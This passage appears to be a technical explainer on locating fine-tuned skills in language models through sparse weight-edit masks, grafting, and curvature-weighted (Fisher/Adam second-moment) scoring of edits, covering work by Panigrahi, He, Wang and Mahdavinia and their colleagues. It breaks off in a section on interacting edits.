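# Locating Skills in Fine-Tuned Language Models with Sparse Weight-Edit Masks

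## Fine-tuning edits, masks and the question of where a skill sits

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that adapts a general language model to a purpose, such as solving maths problems, writing code or following exact formatting instructions. A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. Fine-tuning changes many of these weights by small amounts, but the training procedure doesn't record which changes made the model better at the task.

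A weight-edit mask is one way to find where a skill sits in a fine-tuned model. Researchers keep a chosen share of the weight changes from fine-tuning, reset every other weight to its value before fine-tuning, and test the resulting model. If it still has the skill, the kept changes were enough for it, and their positions form a kind of map. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues named the problem skill localisation in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). They initially expected a skill to be "diffused" through the network. In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025), Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues made maps for a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned five copies of it, each on a different skill, and compared the maps for three: maths (334,252 training examples), code (142,275) and precise instruction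 following (29,980).

### The matrices in a transformer layer

Llama 3.1 8B is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first looks up each token in the token embedding, a table that holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. These lists then pass through 32 layers, each of which adds its output to the lists it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the "residual stream".

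A layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens through 32 heads that work in parallel. Within a head, the query matrix turns one token's list of numbers into a query, and the key matrix turns another token's list into a key. The better the query and key match, as measured by their dot product, the more the first token attends to the second. The value matrix extracts the content to be moved, the head averages that content over the tokens in proportion to attention, and the output matrix converts the average into a form the layer can add to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which, separately from the value and output matrices, which determine what content moves. An edit to a query matrix therefore has a different kind of effect from an edit of the same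 size to a value matrix.

The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Llama-style models use three matrices for it, in the form that *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) writes out for its own models:

W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ]

Here x is the token's current list, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gate and up matrices each turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336. The gate's numbers, after SiLU, scale the up matrix's numbers, and the down matrix turns the result back into 4,096 numbers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives a popular interpretation of an older, two-matrix version, though the formula doesn't depend on it. In this interpretation,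 each number in the wide middle detects some pattern in the text so far, and the last matrix adds content that fits the pattern.

The seven weight types differ greatly in size. Multiplying out the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own report, gives these figures for one layer:

| Weight type | What it does | Weights (millions) | Share of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | with key, sets which tokens attend to which | 16.8 | 7.7% |
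| Key | with query, sets which tokens attend to which | 4.2 | 1.9% |
| Value | extracts the content to move | 4.2 | 1.9% |
| Output | writes the moved content back | 16.8 | 7.7% |
| Gate | scales the detected patterns | 58.7 | 26.9% |
| Up | expands the token's list | 58.7 | 26.9% |
| Down | writes the result back | 58.7 | 26.9% |

Key and value matrices are small because four query heads share each key-value head. Keeping every edit in a value matrix uses as much of the total budget as keeping 7% of the edits in a gate matrix, so a weight type can look almost solid on a map and still hold few of the kept edits.

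Each row of one of these matrices holds all the weights used to compute one output number, and each column holds all the weights that multiply one input number. Each head has a block of 128 consecutive rows in the query matrix and a block of 128 consecutive columns in the output matrix.

### Edits, masks and grafting

The base model is the pretrained model before fine-tuning, with weights w₀. An expert is a copy fine-tuned on one skill, with weights w∗. The edit to a weight is the difference, Δw = w∗ − w₀, and the full list of edits often goes by the name task vector. A mask m holds a one for every edit to keep and a zero for every edit to undo. Grafting combines them:

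w = w₀ + m ∘ Δw

The symbol ∘ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. A mask of all ones gives back the expert, and a mask of all zeros gives back the base model. With four weights it might go like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base w₀ | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Expert w∗ | 0.53 | −0.21 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Edit Δw | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
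| Mask m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grafted w | 0.53 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

This mask keeps two of the four edits, so its density (the share it keeps) and its sparsity (the share it reverts) are both 50%. In a model with eight billion weights, a mask at 99% sparsity has 1% density, which is still 80 million edits.

The example mask reverts the largest of the four edits. A magnitude mask, which keeps the largest edits, would have kept the edits to weights 1 and 3. A curvature-weighted score can rank weight 4 above weight 3 if changing weight 3 barely affects the loss, the error that training minimises.

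Reverting a weight restores its value from the base model, whereas pruning sets it to zero. Pruning damages abilities the base model already had. Panigrahi and colleagues found that pruning without retraining preserved no skill in the model they tested, even when they kept 90% of the weights. Grafting keeps the base model's values for all the weights outside the mask, so it tests only what fine-tuning added.

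### Turning "where" into something testable

To make the question of where a maths skill sits testable, Panigrahi and colleagues required that the mask contain few ones and that the grafted model do about as well on the task as the expert. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, so the informative result is usually a curve of score against mask density. The plot should also show the base model's score, because if the base model already does nearly as well as the expert, even a mask with no ones meets both requirements.

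Passing the test shows that the kept edits are enough, but not that they are the only ones that would be. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) makes the same point about a related experiment that trained only a small, chosen subset of weights. It notes that a sparse subset that supports learning need not be unique. Two masks with little in common could both keep the maths skill, in which case neither would be *the* location of the skill.

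Localisation is **structured** when a small set of edits is enough to produce the skill and those edits are concentrated in particular layers, weight types, rows or columns, so that someone could roughly describe the mask without listing its entries. It is **diffuse** when the sufficient edits are spread over the model about in proportion to the number of weights in each part, or when no small set is enough and the skill fades gradually as edits are removed. A mask can be structured along one axis and diffuse along another, for instance concentrated in a few layers but scattered at random inside each matrix.

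As a baseline, a random mask at 40% density would keep about 1,638 of the 4,096 weights in a query row, with a standard deviation of about 31, so nearly every row would fall between 37% and 43%. A mask in which most rows are almost empty is clearly structured. The same comparison can also detect unevenness too slight to be meaningful, so the size of the departure from the baseline matters, not just whether it is statistically detectable.

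Sparse edits can still be spread widely across a model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes models trained to judge their own knowledge. Applying only the largest 10% of the weight updates to a three-billion-parameter model raised a measure of that ability from 0.29 to 0.86, which was most of the gain from applying them all. An exploratory analysis did not find the influential weights concentrated in any particular layers or component types. A pattern in the edits can also be real but have little to do with the skill. If the maths and code experts show the same empty rows, the training or the base model is a likelier cause than maths.

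### Changed, important and computing parts

Three different facts about a part of a model are easy to confuse: its weights changed, those changes matter, and the computation happens there.

Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights shows how far each one moved, but how many count as changed depends on the cutoff. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning (training by reward), counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than a hundredth of the standard deviation of the base weights. No weights met that cutoff, and the "subnetwork" of 5–30% of weights that others describe appears only at a much looser one. The size of the change also depends on the kind of training. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured the total displacement of the weights in published models. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the method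 used for the Llama experts, moved Olmo-3 by about 15% of the overall size of its weights. Reinforcement learning and training on preferences between answers moved models by around 0.1% or less.

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. Shiromani compared each training stage with random weight changes of the same size. By a standard measure of how far the model's predictions shift, supervised fine-tuning had about five times the effect of a random change, and preference training had about 400 to 23,000 times the effect. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports a similar result for subsets of weights. Training moved randomly chosen subsets about as far as carefully selected ones, but the changes to the random subsets had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Grafting measures effect directly by undoing edits and testing the resulting model. In Panigrahi and colleagues'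 grafting experiments, masks made of the most-moved weights did much worse at low density than masks found by optimisation.

A skill's computation can also happen outside the weights that fine-tuning edits. Suppose the base model has an attention head that copies numbers out of a question. Fine-tuning could leave that head unchanged and edit an earlier layer so that the head receives a cleaner signal. The new skill would then depend on the head, even though the head has no edits. To find such parts, researchers change the signals inside a model as it runs.

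In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied four models of up to seven billion parameters, fine-tuned for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated how much the task score would drop if the signal through each connection between components came from a corrupted prompt. They then compared these estimates, layer by layer, with how far fine-tuning had shifted the attention patterns. The layers that shifted most were not necessarily the most important. Importance was also more concentrated than the attention shift. On a scale from 0 (a single layer) to 1 (an even spread over layers), importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, consistently lower than the attention shift.

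That comparison involves changes in behaviour rather than weights, and a layer's attention can shift merely because the layers below give it different input. *Not How Many, But Which* comes closer to linking the two. Most of its selected weights were in the lower layers, but the predictions decoded from each layer differed most from the base model's in the later layers. An edit's effect can therefore appear many layers away from the edit, and explaining how the model does maths requires evidence beyond the mask.

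### What the map is for

The location of the edits is interesting partly because it could help explain what post-training, the stage that turns a raw pretrained model into a usable one, changes. If the edits that matter for maths were mainly in the query and key matrices, that would hint that fine-tuning had redirected attention among existing abilities. Edits in the feed-forward matrices would make it more plausible that fine-tuning had added new content.

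Mahdavinia and colleagues had a more practical aim. Running a separate expert for every skill is expensive, so engineers try to merge several experts into one model by averaging their weights. Edits that do little for one skill can interfere with edits that matter for another. When the team reverted low-scoring edits before merging its five experts, the merged model averaged 0.582 across five groups of benchmarks, compared with 0.536 for the same merging method without that step and 0.605 for a single model trained on all the skills together. Because the goal is a merged model that works, it hardly matters whether a mask is unique or what its pattern means.

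A map used to limit damage has to do more, because it must show what two skills share. Li and colleagues found that when two dissimilar tasks shared more of their important components, fine-tuning on one tended to hurt the other more. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. However, they mapped the components that carry out the task, and two skills can depend on the same components even if their edit masks barely overlap.

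## Masks learned by optimisation

Researchers first found small sufficient masks by training them. Panigrahi and colleagues froze both the base model and the expert, and searched for the mask whose grafted model had the lowest loss on the task. With L for the task loss and a budget of s edits, the problem is:

minimise L(w₀ + m ∘ Δw) over all masks m with at most s ones

There are far too many possible masks to try them all, and gradient descent can't adjust a list of zeros and ones directly, because it needs quantities that vary smoothly. So the team gave every weight an adjustable number S and passed it through the sigmoid σ, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The mask became:

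m = m₀ ∘ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − m₀) ∘ σ(S)

Here m₀ is a starting mask that keeps the weights that changed most during fine-tuning. At the start, σ(S) is close to zero everywhere, so m is almost the same as m₀. Raising S for a weight gradually removes its edit if m₀ includes it and gradually adds it otherwise. For the main results, m₀ contained the top 0.001% of edits, and the final mask contained at most 0.01%.

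The formula itself doesn't limit the number of ones. Panigrahi and colleagues kept the mask sparse by stopping early, after only 100 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain form of gradient descent on batches of examples. They set the learning rate to ten million, which looks absurd until one writes out the gradient for a single entry of S. Apart from its sign, it is

(∂L/∂w) · Δw · σ(S)(1 − σ(S))

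and all three factors are usually small. The first two multiplied together estimate how much the loss would change if the graft included that edit. The optimisation therefore favours edits that lower the task loss most, given the edits already in the mask.

### What 0.01% of the weights recovered

The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, a model of roughly 100 million weights that fills in blanks in a text. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on 13 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained with SGD on 64 or 4,096 examples per class and left the token embedding fixed.

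With 4,096 examples per class, masks of fewer than 8,500 weights recovered over 95% of the expert's accuracy on every task. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on tasks with one sentence as input (from 92.0% to 91.3%) and by 3.4 points on tasks with two (from 84.3% to 80.9%). With 64 examples per class, masks recovered less than 95% of the expert's accuracy on three of the 13 tasks.

Those percentages flatter the masks somewhat, because the base model could already do part of the work when given a suitable prompt. For four tasks the paper also gives scores for random masks of the same size, which leave the base model practically unchanged. These make it possible to work out how much of the *gain* from fine-tuning the learned mask kept:

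| Task | Random mask | Learned mask | Expert | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 77.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 101% |
| AG News (topic) | 65.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 94% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 50.7 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 91% |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 51.6 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 88% |

Even by this stricter measure, 0.01% of the edits accounted for about 90% or more of the gain from fine-tuning.

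The grafted models were also better calibrated than the experts, meaning that their confidence was closer to how often they were right. Unlike the experts, they were mostly not very confident when they were wrong. The average calibration error fell from 7.5 to 2.5 points on single-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on two-sentence tasks.

For most tasks, the kept edits were mainly in the middle layers. They were concentrated in the value matrices, the first feed-forward matrix and the LayerNorm weights, a small set of weights that rescale each token's list of numbers.

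### Masks and experts that failed

Several simpler ways of choosing edits did much worse than learning a mask. One was to keep the edits to the weights that fine-tuning changed most, even though the learned masks started from these weights and still kept many of them at the end. Keeping only the edits to bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its outputs) also failed.

Panigrahi and colleagues then tried masks made of weights with high Fisher information in the base model. Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a small change in a weight, and is often used to estimate curvature. At 0.01% density, these masks scored 65.1 on QNLI, compared with 84.7 for the learned mask. The overlap between the two kinds of mask (shared edits divided by all edits in either) was under 10% on three of the four tasks and 11.4% on QQP. Two random masks of this size would overlap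 by about 0.005%, so the Fisher masks did include some of the right weights. The test also ignored the size of each edit and measured sensitivity before fine-tuning. It is therefore evidence against using the base model's curvature alone, but weaker evidence about Fast Fisher Grafting (FFG), the method behind the Llama maps, which combines curvature from fine-tuning with edit size.

The result most relevant to later work is that the team found no sparse mask that performed well on either SST-2 or QNLI when they fine-tuned with AdamW, a variant of Adam that most language-model developers use. Sparse grafts worked again when they added an ℓ1 penalty during fine-tuning, which penalises the total distance the weights move. A plausible reason for the failure with AdamW is that Adam rescales each weight's steps, so even weights with tiny gradients move noticeably.

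Whether a skill is localised depends partly on how the expert learned it, so a sparse map from an SGD-trained classifier may not carry over to experts trained differently. FFG needs experts trained with an Adam-type optimiser because it estimates curvature from Adam's running averages.

### Several skills in one model

Panigrahi and colleagues also trained one RoBERTa model on eight tasks at once, then learned a separate mask for each task from the same set of edits. The masks were almost disjoint, though those for related tasks, such as two sentiment tasks or two tasks about whether one sentence implies another, overlapped somewhat more.

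To test whether each mask was specific to its task, they grafted one task's mask and measured the gain on every other task as a share of the full multi-task model's gain. A mask generally helped its own task and a few similar ones. Some transfer ran in only one direction. For example, the mask for MRPC, a paraphrase task, helped with QQP, but the QQP mask didn't help with MRPC. Combining the masks of several tasks kept around 70% of the gains on those tasks, though the masks had not been optimised to work together. Ten further gradient steps raised that to around 80%.

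These masks started empty, with no most-moved weights in m₀. When Panigrahi and colleagues gave every task the same starting mask of most-moved weights, the masks overlapped more, so how little they overlap depends partly on the search. The multi-task model trained with AdamW did have sparse, task-specific grafts without any ℓ1 penalty. The team speculates that having to do well on many tasks together encourages a model to localise its skills.

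### Localize-and-Stitch and TALL-masks

The two best-known follow-ups both came from research on merging models. In *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024), He, Hu and colleagues simplified the optimisation. They dropped the starting mask, used σ(S) itself as the mask, and added a penalty on its total size:

minimise L(w₀ + σ(S) ∘ Δw) + λ‖σ(S)‖₁

Here λ sets the penalty on each unit of mask, so sparsity no longer depends on when the search stops. After training, the method rounds every mask entry to zero or one. On 12 RoBERTa tasks, masks at 1% density gave an average score of 0.804, compared with 0.811 for the experts. That is about 99% of the experts' performance, though the masks were a hundred times as dense as Panigrahi's. Most pairs of masks overlapped by less than 5%, and the kept edits were again concentrated in the LayerNorm weights.

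He and colleagues merge the experts by adding their masked edits to the base model, averaging the edits where masks overlap. The merged RoBERTa model averaged 0.759 across the 12 tasks, compared with 0.675 for a model made by adding up the full sets of edits with a tuned scale. When they have no task data to learn masks from, they keep the largest edits instead, which works best at 5–10% density.

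TALL-masks, despite the similar name and purpose, involve no gradient descent. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, start from the *sum* of several experts' edits and ask which entries of that sum to keep for one task. Their rule keeps an entry when

|Δw of this expert| ≥ λ · |sum of the other experts' edits|

With λ = 1, this gives the mask that brings the rebuilt weights closest to the expert's. Suppose one expert moved a weight by +0.03 and the others together moved it by −0.01. The sum is +0.02, which is closer to +0.03 than zero is, so the rule keeps it. If the others had moved the weight by +0.08, the sum would be +0.11 and zero would be closer, so the rule would drop it. The team tunes λ for each task on validation data.

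On sets of 8 to 20 image-classification tasks, models rebuilt this way kept about 99% or more of the experts' accuracy, which shows that adding the edits did not destroy the information for each task. Wang and colleagues also counted how many tasks' masks included each weight. They call a weight "selfish" if only one mask includes it and "catastrophic" if none does. Removing both kinds usually improved merging.

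However, TALL-masks are hard to interpret as maps of a skill. The rule compares an expert with the other models in the merge, so the same maths expert would get a different mask if those models changed. The masks are also dense. He et al. found that the usual settings of λ kept at least 25% of the weights on average, and that merging with these masks at 1% density worked poorly.

### Does the search find the skill or build it?

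A learned mask may not be good evidence of how the expert does the task. The optimiser selects from millions of edits to reduce the task loss, so it might combine them into a new solution that has little to do with the expert's.

Selection alone can improve a model. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) switched off up to three attention heads in models of about three billion parameters, without any training. They chose the heads by their effect on one set of examples and tested the choice on another. Accuracy rose in all 12 model-task pairs, by between 1.3 and 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for SmolLM3 on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. The final choice there was among only 175 combinations of heads, whereas a mask of several thousand edits allows far more possible choices.

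The difference between finding a sparse skill and building one is clearer when the weights are trained along with the mask. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) learned masks over whole rows and columns of edits in chat models. For an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, masking the existing edits stalled at 28–34% sparsity. Retraining the edits together with the mask reached 81%, because the remaining weights could compensate for those removed. Lin and colleagues openly describe this as construction. Given the gap of about 50 points, it would be misleading to read the retrained mask as a map of the original expert.

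Panigrahi and colleagues never retrain the edits in their main experiments, and several of their results count against the worry:

- **Agreement with the expert.** The graft and the expert gave the same label on 95.2% of test examples in single-sentence tasks and 88.9% in two-sentence tasks. On QNLI, two models with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 76% of the time, and the actual figure was 88.9%. Some of the excess is unsurprising, since hard examples tend to trip up any model.
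- **Retraining the region.** Starting again from the base model and training only the weights in the mask gave 87.4% on QNLI, close to the expert's 88.0%. This is weak evidence about location, because training only the biases gave 87.8%, and the biases had failed as a graft.
- **New kinds of data.** The QNLI graft scored 80.1% on SNLI, a related task it hadn't trained on, compared with 62.1% for the expert. A mask fitted to quirks of the QNLI data should have transferred badly. But a gap of 18 points also means that the graft behaves quite differently from the expert it is meant to explain.
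- **Failed searches.** The search found no working mask when it had to prune the other weights instead of reverting them.

The failed searches seem the most persuasive evidence, and the AdamW result strengthens it. The same optimisation, on the same base model and tasks, found good sparse masks in one kind of expert but not in those trained with AdamW. If it could find a good mask in almost any set of edits, it should have found one in AdamW's too. A more direct control would be to run the search on random edits of the same sizes.

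The edits that SGD made contained tiny subsets sufficient for these tasks, and the search found some of them, but the full expert doesn't necessarily rely on those same edits. The TALL-masks results give another reason for caution. On seven language tasks, the rebuilt models averaged 86.8%, slightly above the experts' 85.9%, and a mask that only preserved a skill would not be expected to raise the score.

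### Generative models

Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers. Panigrahi and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-2 small, which generates text one token at a time, but still used classification tasks. They needed 0.05% of the weights instead of 0.01%.

He and colleagues extended the work to GPT2-XL, using three experts that others had fine-tuned for general reasoning, scientific knowledge and truthfulness. They learned the masks on substitute datasets to avoid training on the benchmarks. At 1% density, the graft scored 0.475 on science, compared with 0.472 for the expert, but its truthfulness score was 0.436, down from the expert's 0.488. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the graft kept 97% of the expert's score, but the expert scored only 0.273 where guessing gives 0.25, so there was hardly any skill to localise.

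Lin and colleagues tested four chat models, three of which are larger than GPT2-XL, with seven or eight billion weights. The results on all four suggest that some behaviours are harder to compress than others. Even with retraining, masks for a Shakespearean writing style reached only 30–55% sparsity and lost much of the style, while masks for a fixed reply or for refusals reached 38–84% and kept the behaviour nearly intact.

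Other researchers choose the parts to graft by hand. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3, Gemma and two older models invented facts about films, then switched between base and expert weights as each model read a sentence. Using the expert's weights only on the first actor's name and on the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge. They also ran the reverse test to check whether the model can do without the grafted parts, which ordinary grafting does not show. With the expert's weights everywhere *except* those positions, accuracy fell to nearly zero. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) works at a much coarser scale, copying whole layers from a reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned one.

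Learning a mask over the individual weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B would mean training eight billion extra parameters per skill. Mahdavinia and colleagues avoid this by scoring each edit separately with FFG, so their masks don't come from a search that could combine edits into a new solution.

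## How the curvature-weighted score is computed

FFG gives each edit a score that estimates how much the loss would rise from undoing that edit alone. The score is the square of the edit times the curvature at that weight, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its trained value. The formula comes from a 1989 method for shrinking neural networks.

### From deleting a weight to undoing an edit

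Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to find out which weights they could delete from a trained network with the least harm. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If every weight i moves by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

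where the last sum runs over all pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, and Hᵢᵢ is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as the weight moves. Hᵢⱼ is how much moving weight j changes the slope along weight i. Together the H values form a square matrix, the Hessian, with the curvatures on its diagonal.

Le Cun and colleagues made three simplifications:

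- **Training has reached a minimum.** The slopes are then zero, so the first sum disappears, and none of the curvatures is negative.
- **Weights don't interact.** The last sum disappears too, and the cost of deleting several weights is just the sum of their separate costs.
- **The loss is close to quadratic.** The formula can then leave out all higher-order terms.

That leaves ½·Hᵢᵢ·δᵢ² for each weight. Deleting a weight changes it from wᵢ to zero, so δᵢ = −wᵢ and the estimated increase in loss is ½·Hᵢᵢ·wᵢ², which they called the weight's saliency.

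Le Cun and colleagues tested it on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that reads handwritten digits. The error rose much less when they deleted the weights with the lowest saliency first than when they deleted the smallest weights first. The predicted rise in error agreed well with the actual rise for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the error rose faster than predicted, which they attributed to interactions and higher-order terms. They could delete about 60% of the weights with almost no loss of performance, but only by retraining the network afterwards, a step FFG doesn't include.

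To score edits instead of weights, one replaces deletion with reversion. Undoing an edit moves the weight from w∗ back to w₀, so δ = −Δw and the cost becomes

½ · H · Δw²

The formula squares the edit, so its direction doesn't affect the score. *Optimal Brain Iterative Merging* (2025), a method for merging language models, had already scored edits this way. FFG's main novelty is where it gets the curvature.

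The assumption that training has reached a minimum is less likely to hold here than it was for a small digit-recognition model. Mahdavinia and colleagues trained each expert on its data once, in batches of 128 examples, which took about 2,600 steps for maths, 1,100 for code and only 234 for instruction following. The learning rate shrank on a fixed schedule, so the weights would have stopped moving whether or not the slope had reached zero. If some slope remains, the discarded term g·Δw may matter more than the curvature term, especially for tiny edits, because it shrinks in proportion to the edit while the curvature term shrinks with the edit's square. Panigrahi and colleagues' learned masks relied on this same product of slope and edit.

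The curvatures may not all be positive either. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes the Hessian of a model for images and text as "strongly indefinite", meaning the loss curved upwards in some directions and downwards in others, which can't happen at a minimum.

### Fisher information in place of the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of training methods, calculates that a model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries, or about four billion gigabytes. Eight billion weights would need 64 times as much. The score uses only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight, but computing even those eight billion second derivatives would take extra computation on the training data. Researchers therefore usually estimate curvature from first derivatives, which training computes anyway.

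The standard way to do this is with Fisher information. For a given input x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token y. Draw one token from those probabilities, calculate how its log-probability changes with a weight, and square the result. The Fisher information for that weight is the average over many inputs and many draws:

Fᵢᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)², with y drawn from the model's own predictions

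The average squared first derivative of log p(y|x) equals the average curvature of −log p(y|x), so squared first derivatives can replace second derivatives. This holds only if the tokens y are drawn from the model.

The **empirical Fisher** has the same formula, except that y is the token that comes next in the training data. It is convenient because training already computes those gradients, but the identity no longer holds. For example, suppose a model with a single weight w answers a yes-or-no question and gives the correct answer probability p = σ(w), where σ is the sigmoid. The curvature of the loss and the Fisher information are both p(1 − p), but the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)².

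| Probability of the correct answer | Curvature and Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The empirical Fisher is too high where the model is wrong and too low where it is confidently right, but these errors can cancel out. If a model is always 90% sure and is right nine times out of ten, the empirical Fisher averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is the true curvature. If the model is right every time, the empirical Fisher is 0.01, nine times too low. The empirical Fisher therefore measures curvature reliably only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

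### Adam's second moment

The Adam optimiser keeps a running average v for every weight, its second moment, and updates it at each step:

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

In this formula g is the gradient averaged over the current batch, and β₂ is a constant slightly below 1. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of v, so that weights with large gradients don't take huge steps. (This also means that v helps to determine the size of the edits themselves.) Because v is an average of squared gradients on real training data, it looks a lot like the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, and it is already there when training ends. FFG uses it in place of the curvature:

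s = v · Δw²

The factor of ½ is gone because it multiplies every score equally and can't change their order.

There are two differences between v and the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher squares each example's gradient and then averages, whereas Adam averages the gradients of 128 examples and then squares. Mahdavinia and colleagues prove that if a weight's expected gradient is zero, v is on average the empirical Fisher divided by the batch size, which again leaves the order unchanged. If the expected gradient isn't zero, the same algebra gives

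128 × average of (batch gradient)² = average of (example gradient)² + 127 × (expected gradient)²

The factor of 127 makes this estimate sensitive to any remaining slope. If a weight's expected gradient is a tenth the size of a typical example's gradient, the estimate more than doubles. Weights that training was still pushing in a consistent direction would move up the ranking even if their curvature were ordinary.

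The other difference is that the empirical Fisher describes the finished expert, while v also includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. With Adam's usual setting of β₂ = 0.999, about two-thirds of v would come from the last thousand steps of the maths run. For the instruction-following expert, v would reflect the whole run, because the run was so short that its first steps would count almost 80% as much as its last.

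### The two assumptions

The argument of Mahdavinia and colleagues that v measures curvature depends on two assumptions about the finished expert.

The first assumption is **local linearity**, meaning that the model's raw output scores, the logits, change in proportion to small changes in the weights. The Hessian is the sum of two parts, one that needs only first derivatives of the logits and one that multiplies the model's prediction errors by second derivatives of the logits. If the logits are linear in the weights, the second part is zero. Mahdavinia and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks reach this state late in training, though not at the beginning. A single pass of fine-tuning may be too short to reach it. The score also requires the approximation to hold all the way back to the base model's value, not just close to the expert.

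The second assumption is **perfect calibration**, meaning that the model's next-token probabilities equal the true probabilities for every input. This is much stronger than the usual meaning of calibration, in which confidence only has to match accuracy on average. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, point out that the Hessian, the Fisher and the average of squared gradients coincide when the model matches the data distribution. Calibration is the most important assumption because, when it holds, the prediction errors average out to zero for each input and local linearity isn't needed.

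It is also the more doubtful one. The RoBERTa experts of Panigrahi and colleagues were poorly calibrated even by the usual, weaker definition. The Llama experts may be better calibrated, since they saw each example only once and had little chance to memorise answers, but Mahdavinia and colleagues assume this without measuring it. Reaching a minimum wouldn't guarantee calibration either, because, as *Ember* (2026) notes, an average gradient of zero does not establish that the model's distribution matches the data's.

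### FFG step by step

The method needs the base weights w₀, the expert weights w∗, the saved v for every weight, and a target density such as 40%. It then works as follows:

1. Subtract the base weights from the expert weights to get every edit Δw.
2. Calculate the score s = v · Δw² for every edit.
3. Rank all the scores in a single list that covers every layer and every weight type.
4. Find the cut-off score that leaves the chosen share of edits above it.
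5. Graft the edits above the cut-off and revert the rest.

This takes no training, data or gradient calculations, but it requires a saved copy of v, which takes up 29.9 GB for Llama 3.1 8B (Mahdavinia and colleagues also tried a heavily compressed version). Developers rarely publish their optimiser files, so outsiders can't run FFG on most released models.

The four weights from the earlier grafting example show how the ranking works. The values of v are invented, and much larger than real ones, to keep the arithmetic simple:

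| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit Δw | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| Second moment v | 4 | 9 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Score v·Δw² | 0.0036 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0024 |
| Rank by size of edit | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank by score | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

At 50% density, FFG keeps the edits to weights 1 and 4 instead of the two largest. Weight 3 has the largest edit but the lowest score, below even that of an edit a quarter of its size. Because the score squares the edit, an edit half as large needs four times the curvature to get the same score.

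Because step 3 ranks all the edits in a single list, the masks can show differences between layers: a layer may keep nearly all its edits or nearly none. If FFG kept 40% of the edits in each matrix separately, every matrix would have the same density, and the map could show patterns only within matrices. Using a single list requires v to be comparable between matrices. If v overstated curvature by a factor of two in all the value matrices and were exact elsewhere, the ranking within each matrix would not change. But the global ranking would favor edits in the value matrices, and the map would show a concentration caused by the error.

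### Edits that interact

Even with the exact curvature of every weight, the score could be badly wrong about *groups* of edits, because it leaves out the interaction terms Hᵢⱼ. Take two weights with this Hessian:

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

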